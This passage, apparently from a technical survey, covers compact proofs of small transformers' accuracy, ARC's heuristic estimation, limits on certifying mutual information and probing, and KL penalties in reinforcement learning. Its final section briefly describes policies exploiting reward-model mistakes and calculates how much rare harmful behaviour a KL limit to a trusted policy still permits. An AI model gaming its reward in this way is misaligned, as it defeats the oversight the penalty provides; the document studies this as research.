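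A proof in effect gives the unexplained parts of the model the values that would lower its accuracy most, rather than averages or values from other inputs. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. A mistaken explanation therefore loosens the bound but can't make it false.

### Finding the largest of K numbers

Gross and colleagues' test case is a transformer that reads $K$ whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. With $K=4$, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

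The networks all solve the task in much the same way. The attention circuit gives more weight to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4. Given 50, 48, 20 and 10, a typical network puts about 92% of the weight on 50 and nearly all the rest on 48. The output circuit then copies whatever the head attends to, so 50 gets the highest score. A direct path from the last number to the output also affects the scores slightly.

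The attention circuit is also very simple. The score it assigns to each pair of last number and attended number depends almost entirely on the attended number. The 64 × 64 matrix of scores is therefore nearly rank one, and its largest singular value is around 620 times the second largest. A proof can replace the matrix with one list of 64 scores, as long as it accounts for the small remainder.

### What cheaper proofs can guarantee

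The brute-force proof takes about $2^{47}$ operations for $K=4$, and each extra number multiplies the possible inputs by 64. For $K=20$ it would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

Another proof needs much less computation because it uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. A mixture of several wrong numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone, so the program only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For the input 12, 31, 50, 20, it checks combinations of 50 and 20 with 12, and of 50 and 20 with 31. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, whatever the value of $K$, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% and needs about four million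 times fewer operations than brute force.

Another 100 strategies, for a total of 102, avoid going through every combination of three numbers. If the third number is well below the largest, these sub-cubic proofs assume it is whichever such number would do the most harm. They also find the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can combine cases that never occur together.

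For example, suppose one part adds $y$ to the right answer's lead and another part subtracts $y$, give or take 0.1, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The total is never below −0.1. But a program that minimises the two parts separately uses $y=0$ for the first and $y=10$ for the second, and gets −10.1. Moving the second part's average, $-y$, into the first part before minimising brings the bound back to −0.1. In the Max-of-4 networks, this doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

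| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Low-rank attention, remainder bounded by singular values alone | $2^{22}$ | 28.4% |
| Low-rank direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct path, remainder bounded by singular values alone | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |
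| Most compressed attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The bound of 0.0003% is far below the accuracy of guessing at random (1.6%) or always answering 63 (6.1%). It guarantees that the network is right on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, yet the proof takes as much computation as one that guarantees 63.3%. The two proofs differ only in how they treat the remainder. The weaker one uses a singular value to limit the remainder's overall size, which includes shifts that raise every answer's score equally and so can't change which answer the network picks. The better proof limits only the differences between scores.

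The cubic proof still gives fairly good bounds for longer inputs, and it runs in under two minutes even for $K=20$. The last column gives the accuracy of always answering 63, which rises with $K$ because a longer list is more likely to contain 63.

| $K$ | Brute-force operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Most compressed | Always answering 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2^{47}$ | 95.3% | 70.2% | 28.3% | 6.1% |
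| 5 | $2^{54}$ | 94.1% | 70.5% | 33.5% | 7.6% |
| 10 | $2^{86}$ | 91.4% | 67.4% | 39.0% | 14.6% |
| 20 | $2^{148}$ | 88.4% | 56.1% | 32.1% | 27.0% |

The most compressed proof looks stable from row to row, but at $K=20$ it guarantees little more than a constant answer would achieve.

For a given proof strategy, the bound is tighter for networks whose attention circuit is closer to rank one, as expected if tightness measures how well the explanation fits. But across strategies, proofs that rely on more of the explanation give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because a shorter description of a network usually leaves more out.

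### How small errors compound

The main obstacle to proofs that need less computation is that small errors without known structure can add up. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a rank-one approximation and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the resulting accuracy bound was trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would show that most of the errors cancel, but the proof was meant to avoid that calculation.

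If 100 errors of 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 1. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1, because it grows with the square root of the number of errors. With 10,000 errors, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is 1.

When four matrices with inner width $d$ are multiplied, each entry of the result is a sum of $d^3$ products. In the table, each product of remainders is assumed to have a size of 0.001. For the typical total, the sign of each product is also assumed to be random.

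| Inner width | Products per entry | Worst-case total | Typical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (the Max-of-4 networks) | 32,768 | 33 | 0.18 |
| 768 | 453 million | 453,000 | 21 |
| 4,096 | 69 billion | 69 million | 262 |

In the Max-of-4 networks, the attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 1.24. An error of 0.18 would rarely change which number gets the most attention, but an error of 33 easily could. The ratio between the two totals grows with width, from 181 in the first row to about 262,000 in the last.

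A proof can't just assume that the signs are random, because the weights are fixed numbers that might happen to line up. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

### Modular addition and permutations

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a transformer with an MLP layer. The network adds numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and the MLP's 512 neurons combine these waves by approximating an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle under a curve.

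Running every input shows that the approximation is off by 3–5% on average. Yip and colleagues proved that the error is at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency, without running every input and in time proportional to the number of weights. They treat an error bound of 100% as vacuous, so these bounds are informative, but they are roughly 11 to 16 times too loose. The proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that errors in neighbouring rectangles never cancel.

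Compact proofs can also help choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into a third. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the task is symmetric, one run of the idealised network is enough to find the right answer's lead over the other answers on every input. The program then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised network's, and counts the real network as correct on an input if the lead exceeds this limit.

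An older explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. The new one gave a bound near 100% for about half of them and 0% for most of the others. It took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Inspection showed that 45 of the networks departed from the new explanation in identifiable ways, and the average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. The vacuous bounds therefore often reflected real gaps in the explanation.

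However, the older explanation scores zero even though it correctly describes some properties of these networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous one is only weak evidence against it, because the proof may have been looser than necessary. Earlier tests based on interventions had the opposite weakness, since they gave similar results on a network for which the older explanation could not be right.

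*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations, says that compact proofs test accuracy and simplicity together. It also cites a 2025 follow-up by Jaburi and colleagues.

### An attempt on a language model

In all this work, researchers wrote the proofs by hand for one task and one kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers. The proof follows the reconstruction error through the network. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error at layer $l$, then

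$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+t_l.$$

Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch the difference between two sets of activations, and $t_l$ is an upper bound on the new error from predicting that layer's activations from the features.

The stretching factors multiply from layer to layer. If each of 16 steps adds an error of 0.1 and does not amplify existing errors, the bound on the final error is 1.6. If each step can also double existing errors, the bound is about 6,554. Real errors may rarely point in the direction that a layer stretches most, but the bound has to cover the case where they always do.

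For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave non-vacuous bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from interactions between features, because a neuron responds to the sum of its inputs and not to each feature separately. An extra training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. With one penalised crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty could reduce $t_l$, but it does not address the stretching factors.

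### Estimates that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. A proof has to account for every harmful interaction between a network's parts, including those nobody has reason to expect. ARC's alternative is a heuristic estimate, which treats the parts as independent until someone points out a connection. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out this presumption of independence in 2022.

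Mathematicians often reason this way informally. Proving that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros is very hard, but treating the digits as random gives that answer at once. For a sum of many small errors, the presumption gives the typical total instead of the worst case. ARC's heuristic estimate for the Max-of-K network roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds do.

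However, the estimate can be badly wrong. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$, which is too small for sampling to measure. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. A worst-case bound would have accounted for this possibility. ARC proposes to address this by searching thoroughly for structure and revising the estimate whenever it finds some.

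ARC also needs a way to tell good heuristic explanations from bad ones, since there is no proof to check. One proposal, surprise accounting, adds up the bits of coincidence in the explanation and the bits it leaves unexplained. In ARC's example, a circuit of logic gates outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, this is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit of explanation and reduces the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other lengthens the explanation to 23 bits but leaves nothing unexplained, so the total falls to 23.

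A reader objected that this starts from a fact already known, whereas safety researchers want to find out whether a model will ever do something bad. ARC replied that researchers could explain why the behaviour is rare in samples, then use the explanation to estimate how rare it really is.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete standard, the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be no longer than the network's description, up to a constant factor. The first version of the principle had a trivial solution, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The estimator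 must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure, but ARC has no formal definition of this.

The most developed result is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular random MLP without running it on any input. They start from the known input distribution and approximate the neurons' means, correlations and higher-order statistics layer by layer.

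This works because the neurons in a wide random network are nearly independent. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width of each layer, so terms with high powers of it quickly become negligible. The approximation therefore improves as width grows, while worst-case bounds get looser.

Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their best method needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations in total, a factor of $n$ fewer. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a target error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. It doesn't cover ReLU networks, but the experiments used ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Their methods beat sampling there across seven orders of magnitude of computation,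 and the best savings were more than a hundredfold.

The new method's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. $N$ samples provide almost no information about events with probability much lower than $1/N$. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ to within 30%.

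Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the method's error limit rises with depth. They propose that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ is the number of neurons in each, and $K$ is the highest order of statistic that the method tracks. Going from four layers of 256 neurons to 32 layers of the same width raises $L/n$ from 1/64 to 1/8, which makes the conjectured limit 512 times higher for $K=3$. The calculations also rely on series that may never converge. According to a comment on ARC's 2025 progress update, this becomes a problem when the target error is very small.

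Beating random sampling doesn't necessarily require understanding the network either. The first round of a public contest on the same problem used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). One entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than the reference sampler's in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. The entry ran every network on the same fixed set of evenly spread inputs. ARC's requirement that estimates be mechanistic would exclude this approach, so the missing definition of "mechanistic" matters.

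The biggest limitation is that these networks are untrained. Training can create the kind of higher-order structure that the method leaves out, and ARC expects the estimator to need extra advice about which structure to track. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained.

ARC doesn't require the estimator to check this advice. False advice could make a heuristic estimate too high or too low, whereas a false explanation can only loosen a compact proof's bound. ARC defends its approach by saying that a separate algorithm would build the advice by observing training, and that the whole procedure would be guaranteed accurate on average over the randomness of training. That guarantee would still allow large errors for a few networks.

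There is also no agreed test of whether a heuristic estimator reasons well. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could correct any errors it could predict. But the paper finds that it can be hard to tell whether an estimator meets this standard, and identifies barriers in two estimation problems to building an accurate estimator that meets it.

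## Mutual information: what finite samples can certify

In most of the cases so far, an error grows with the system. For mutual information, the problem is that the amount anyone can certify from samples barely grows, even though the true value can grow with the system's entropy.

The mutual information between a layer's activations and the model's input would show how much of the input the layer keeps. Mutual information with a concept, such as a word's part of speech, would show how well an ideal observer could identify the concept from the activations, however the layer encodes it. Measuring the first quantity is subject to a statistical limit, and measuring the second gives a trivial result.

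### The log N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes $N$ samples of two variables and returns a lower bound on their mutual information. The bound must be correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that with 50 or more samples, the procedure will return at most

$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

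with a probability of at least 96%, however large the true value is. Doubling the number of samples raises this cap by only 2 bits. It is about 47 bits for a million samples and 87 bits for a trillion.

Suppose $X$ is a string of 1,000 random bits and $Y$ is a copy of it, so they share 1,000 bits of information. The cap reaches 1,000 bits only at about $2^{496}$ samples, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. McAllester and Stratos also prove a stricter cap of $\ln N$ for lower bounds on KL divergence when the researcher knows one distribution exactly and has only samples from the other. Under that cap, certifying 1,000 bits would take $2^{1000}$ samples.

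The limit exists because a sample can't distinguish a high-entropy source from one with far fewer values that happen not to repeat. A second source could pick from a fixed list of 50 million strings, chosen at random in advance. Its entropy would be less than 26 bits, but 1,000 samples from it would have only a 1% chance of containing a repeat, and without a repeat they would look like samples from the 1,000-bit source. A valid lower bound has to stay below 26 bits for the source with the list, so it will almost always stay below 26 bits for the other source too. The list has to grow in proportion to $N^2$ to keep repeats rare, which produces the $2\ln N$ in the limit.

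The limit applies only to procedures that work for every distribution, so assumptions about the distribution can help. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports reliable estimates for 500-dimensional data from as few as 256 samples, provided a few latent dimensions account for the dependence.

### Contrastive bounds

A popular way to estimate mutual information is to train a classifier on a matching task. The classifier is given one value of $Y$ and $K$ candidate values of $X$, and picks the one paired with $Y$. The estimate is $\log K$ minus the classifier's loss. The loss can't be negative, so with a batch of 4,096 candidates the estimate can't exceed 12 bits.

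It can fall short well before that. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that if the true value is $I$ bits, even a perfect classifier gives at most

$$I-\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{2^{I}-1}{K}\right).$$

| True mutual information (bits) | Highest possible estimate with 4,096 candidates (bits) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.99 |
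| 8 | 7.91 |
| 12 | 11.00 |
| 16 | 11.91 |
| 1,000 | 12.00 |

An estimate close to 12 bits is therefore almost no help in telling 16 bits from 1,000.

Some estimators avoid the cap by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos train one model to predict $X$ alone and another to predict $X$ from $Y$, then subtract the second loss from the first. In a test with batches of 128 samples and a true value of 106.3 nats, this gave 104.2 nats, while the contrastive estimate stayed at $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$ nats. For pairs of related news articles, it gave a plausible 120 bits. For randomly shuffled pairs, it gave −2.4 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so this shows that the method can err in either direction.

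The estimate for news articles could also be far too high. Each loss is only an upper bound on an entropy, and McAllester and Stratos point out that nobody can rule out that a much better model could predict the articles far more accurately. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found no estimator that was best in every setting.

### Every layer can have the same information

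The log N limit matters much less for concepts with few possible values. A part-of-speech label with 16 options has at most 4 bits of entropy, so a few thousand samples can be enough. But the true mutual information may be the same for every layer.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that different inputs always give different activations. Let $S$ be the input, $h(S)$ the activations and $T$ the concept. Processing a variable can't add information about $T$, and under this assumption the processing can be reversed, so

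$$I(T;S)\ \ge\ I(T;h(S))\ \ge\ I\big(T;h^{-1}(h(S))\big)=I(T;S).$$

The activations have exactly as much information about the concept as the input does. If the input is a 20-digit number, for example, every layer that keeps inputs distinct has full information about whether the number is prime, even if the network is untrained.

The assumption is realistic for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard conditions, transformers almost surely give different prompts different activations at the last token, before and after training. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none in which both prompts had the same activations. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the activations of GPT-2 small without error. Such a layer preserves all of the input's entropy, so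 its mutual information with the input is known before any sampling, even though no realistic sample could certify it.

Researchers usually estimate a layer's information about a concept with a probe. The concept's entropy minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues argue for estimating it with the most powerful probe available. Using this approach in 11 languages, they compared BERT, a language model whose activations depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of the languages, by less than 9% of the concept's entropy.

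In the other six, the estimate for BERT was slightly lower. The true value can't be lower, because BERT's activations determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The probes had failed to extract all the information because their training data was limited. Differences like these depend on how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

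### Control tasks

One approach is to check how much a probe could have learned by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model.

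| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise random tags very well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

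Control tasks are built on the assumption that memorising words is a confound. Pimentel and colleagues reply that memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects instead that a probe's score on random labels may not come from the probe alone. A layer that makes words easy to identify also makes their random labels easier to learn.

The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of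 about 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by how hard it is to learn as well as by its errors. In their setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the receiver has all the labels. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

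The table shows results for ELMo, with the random tags from the control task for comparison.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten, but the probe was more accurate for the random tags in eight.

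This method's results depend on the type of probe, the training procedure and the amount of data. ELMo's first layer needs about 0.1 bits per label, averaged over 950,000 labels, and part of that comes from learning the probe. That part shrinks as the number of labels grows. With a sufficiently flexible probe and unlimited data, the bits per label would approach the same value for every layer that keeps inputs distinct, and the trivial result would return.

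Different ways of computing the code can disagree too. Voita and Titov also used a version that transmits the probe's weights explicitly, and compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the word vectors were random. On a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, this version gave 56.8 kilobits for the trained second layer and 54.3 for the random one, so the random layer did better. With the batch-by-batch code, the trained layer did better, at 55 kilobits against 65. The two methods agreed on most other comparisons.

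### Information that a limited observer can use

An encrypted message has as much information about its subject as the original text does, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to such a reader, represented by a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

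The usable information in $X$ is the loss of the best allowed predictor that doesn't see $X$, minus the loss of the best one that does. If $\mathcal V$, the family of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A later layer can therefore have more usable information about a concept than an earlier one.

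Usable information is also much easier to certify. If the family of predictors is simple enough and its losses are bounded, the estimation error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples. For the 1,000-bit string and its copy, the usable information is about 985 bits if predictors can only guess each bit of $Y$ from the matching bit of $X$, with probabilities between 1% and 99%. With a million samples, the theorem's sampling error is about 40 bits at 98% confidence, plus a smaller term for the family's complexity. At the same sample size, the cap on certifiable mutual information was 47 bits.

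This doesn't contradict the log N limit, because usable information isn't a lower bound on mutual information. If the strings came from the list of 50 million, the mutual information would be less than 26 bits, but the usable information would still be about 985, because a reader who predicts one bit at a time can't use the list. The result is therefore only as meaningful as the choice of family, and it assumes that training finds the best predictor in that family. With linear probes, as with linear alignment maps in causal abstraction, the question is whether the network itself extracts information linearly.

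### Comparing probes with the input text

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, without the model's activations. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The normalised score is the share of the gap between them, called the headroom, that the probe recovers, as in the recovery scores for circuits.

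Garg first tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be computed exactly. When the data changed, the ceiling for one quantity fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the new data contained less information about that quantity. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would suggest a worse representation, but the share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

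Garg then revisited four well-known claims about language models and a model trained on the board game Othello. The floors came from short sequences of letters or words in the text or, for Othello, from a record of who placed each disc, which does not include later moves flipping discs to the other colour.

| Claim | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 represents locations in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −16% to 4% |
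| The Othello model linearly represents squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| The Othello model linearly represents squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| A truth probe trained on number comparisons works on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Llama-2-Chat represents a user's age, gender, education and status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Too little headroom to tell |

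The raw scores are a poor guide to which claims hold up. The user-attribute probes score about as high as the truth probe, but a simple text classifier predicts those attributes nearly as well, because the role-played conversations were written to reveal them. The model may still represent the attributes, but these scores can't show that it does. Llama-2's map of the world does better than its map of New York. The letters in a place name give a floor of 0.61 for world locations, yet the published probes for world and US places recover 63–77% of the headroom.

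These shares depend on the features chosen for the floor. Garg had to set the ceiling to 1 for the language models, which can only understate a probe's share, but a more powerful text classifier would raise the floor and could lower the share. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a perfect classifier with access to the full text would leave no headroom. The comparison works only because the baseline is limited, and even a high share doesn't show that the model uses the information.

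Methods that describe activations in words need the same baseline. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested methods that feed one model's activations into a second model, which answers questions about them, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the better method averaged 64% over six types of question. The same model averaged 64% when given only the original text.

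Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On four of the six types, answers based on the reconstructed text were at least as accurate as those from the better method. The activations may therefore have served mainly as a copy of the prompt. In a further test, the second model stored facts that the first did not, and its answers often came from its own stored information.

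## KL limits that keep a policy close to a trusted one

The KL divergence between two language models is fairly easy to estimate, because each model gives an exact probability for any text. Engineers rely on this in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a reward for each one, and gradually comes to favour the kinds that score well. To stop the model's policy (its rule for choosing outputs) from drifting too far, they often penalise its KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training. The training objective is then

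$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The reward often comes from a model trained on human preferences, and a policy can score well by exploiting that model's mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the main purpose of the KL penalty is to limit the damage from these mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that when a policy moved too far from its reference, its true performance began to fall.

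The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference can't exceed $1/\beta$, because the penalty would then outweigh any possible gain in reward. A $\beta$ of 0.05 therefore limits the divergence to at most 20 nats per response.

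The penalty can also be seen as a safety measure. $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is large if the policy often does something that the reference almost never does, and infinite if the reference never does it. A policy with a small divergence from a trusted reference should therefore avoid whatever the reference avoids. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) express this idea in the title of their paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They note that limiting total variation distance instead would be much worse. A limit of 0.01 would let the policy do something 1% of the time even if the reference never does it.

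### How much a KL budget allows

Suppose an event has probability $p$ under the reference policy. We can make it certain by sampling from the reference and keeping only the outputs in which the event happens. This multiplies the probability of each of those outputs by $1/p$, so the KL divergence from the reference is $\ln(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-million event, it is 13.8 nats. Any other policy that always produces the event has a larger divergence, as *ThinkSafe* (2026) proves for policies that must pass a safety filter.

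Making the event merely likely costs much less. To raise its probability from $p$ to $q$, a policy needs at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{nats}.$$

| New probability of the event | Cost if $p$ is one in a million | Cost if $p$ is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.22 nats |
| 10% | 1.1 nats | 2.4 nats |
| 50% | 6.2 nats | 13.1 nats |
| 100% | 13.8 nats | 27.6 nats |

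A budget of 0.1 nats sounds strict, but it allows a one-in-a-million disaster to happen more than 1% of the time.

Removing bad behaviour can require very little KL divergence from the reference policy. If 1% of the reference's responses are harmful, a policy that never gives them can have a divergence of only 0.01 nats. The penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, regardless of whether the change is good or bad.

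### Limits per token and limits per episode

KL divergence adds up over tokens, so an average limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 100 nats over an episode of 10,000 tokens. That is enough for a policy to make an event certain when its probability under the trusted policy is about $10^{-44}$.

An exact passage of text normally has a tiny probability. If a model's average loss is 1 nat per token, a typical passage of 100 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-43}$. Safety depends on the total probability of a whole class of outputs, such as all the ways of writing working malware. Even if the trusted policy gives that class a total probability of only $10^{-43}$, a policy within a KL limit of 100 nats can produce an output from it every time.

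An average limit also lets the policy use its whole allowance on a few tokens. A cap on every token prevents this, but small changes can still add up, as they did for the biased coins. If the reference makes 10,000 independent choices between two equally likely words, a cap of 0.01 nats per choice lets the policy pick one word at least 5,700 times in most episodes. The reference would pick that word as often with probability below $10^{-44}$.

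A limit of 20 nats on the whole episode is much stricter. However long the episode, the policy can't make an event certain if its probability under the reference policy is below about one in 485 million. But the policy also has less freedom at each token, because 20 nats spread over 10,000 tokens averages only 0.002 nats per token.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common training arrangement in which the reward arrives at the end of a response but the KL penalty applies at every token. Some systems also divide the penalty by the length of the response, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). How much a limit on this average allows depends partly on how the model splits text into tokens. According to the same guide, "2024" can take from one to four tokens, so a fixed limit per token can allow up to four times as much total KL for the same text.

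A policy can diverge less than its KL limit allows, though. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studies text from a mixture of two models and derives a bound that grows with the number of tokens on which the models may differ. It notes that the actual divergence per token is typically far below the limit when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. This improves responses while keeping the KL divergence from the reference policy small. Researchers often gave this divergence as exactly $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if the reference policy outputs "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the true divergence never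 exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

The bound is about 1.8 nats for $n=16$ and 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$, however long the responses are. But it applies to only one selection, so choosing the best of 16 versions for each of 100 successive paragraphs raises the bound to about 184 nats.

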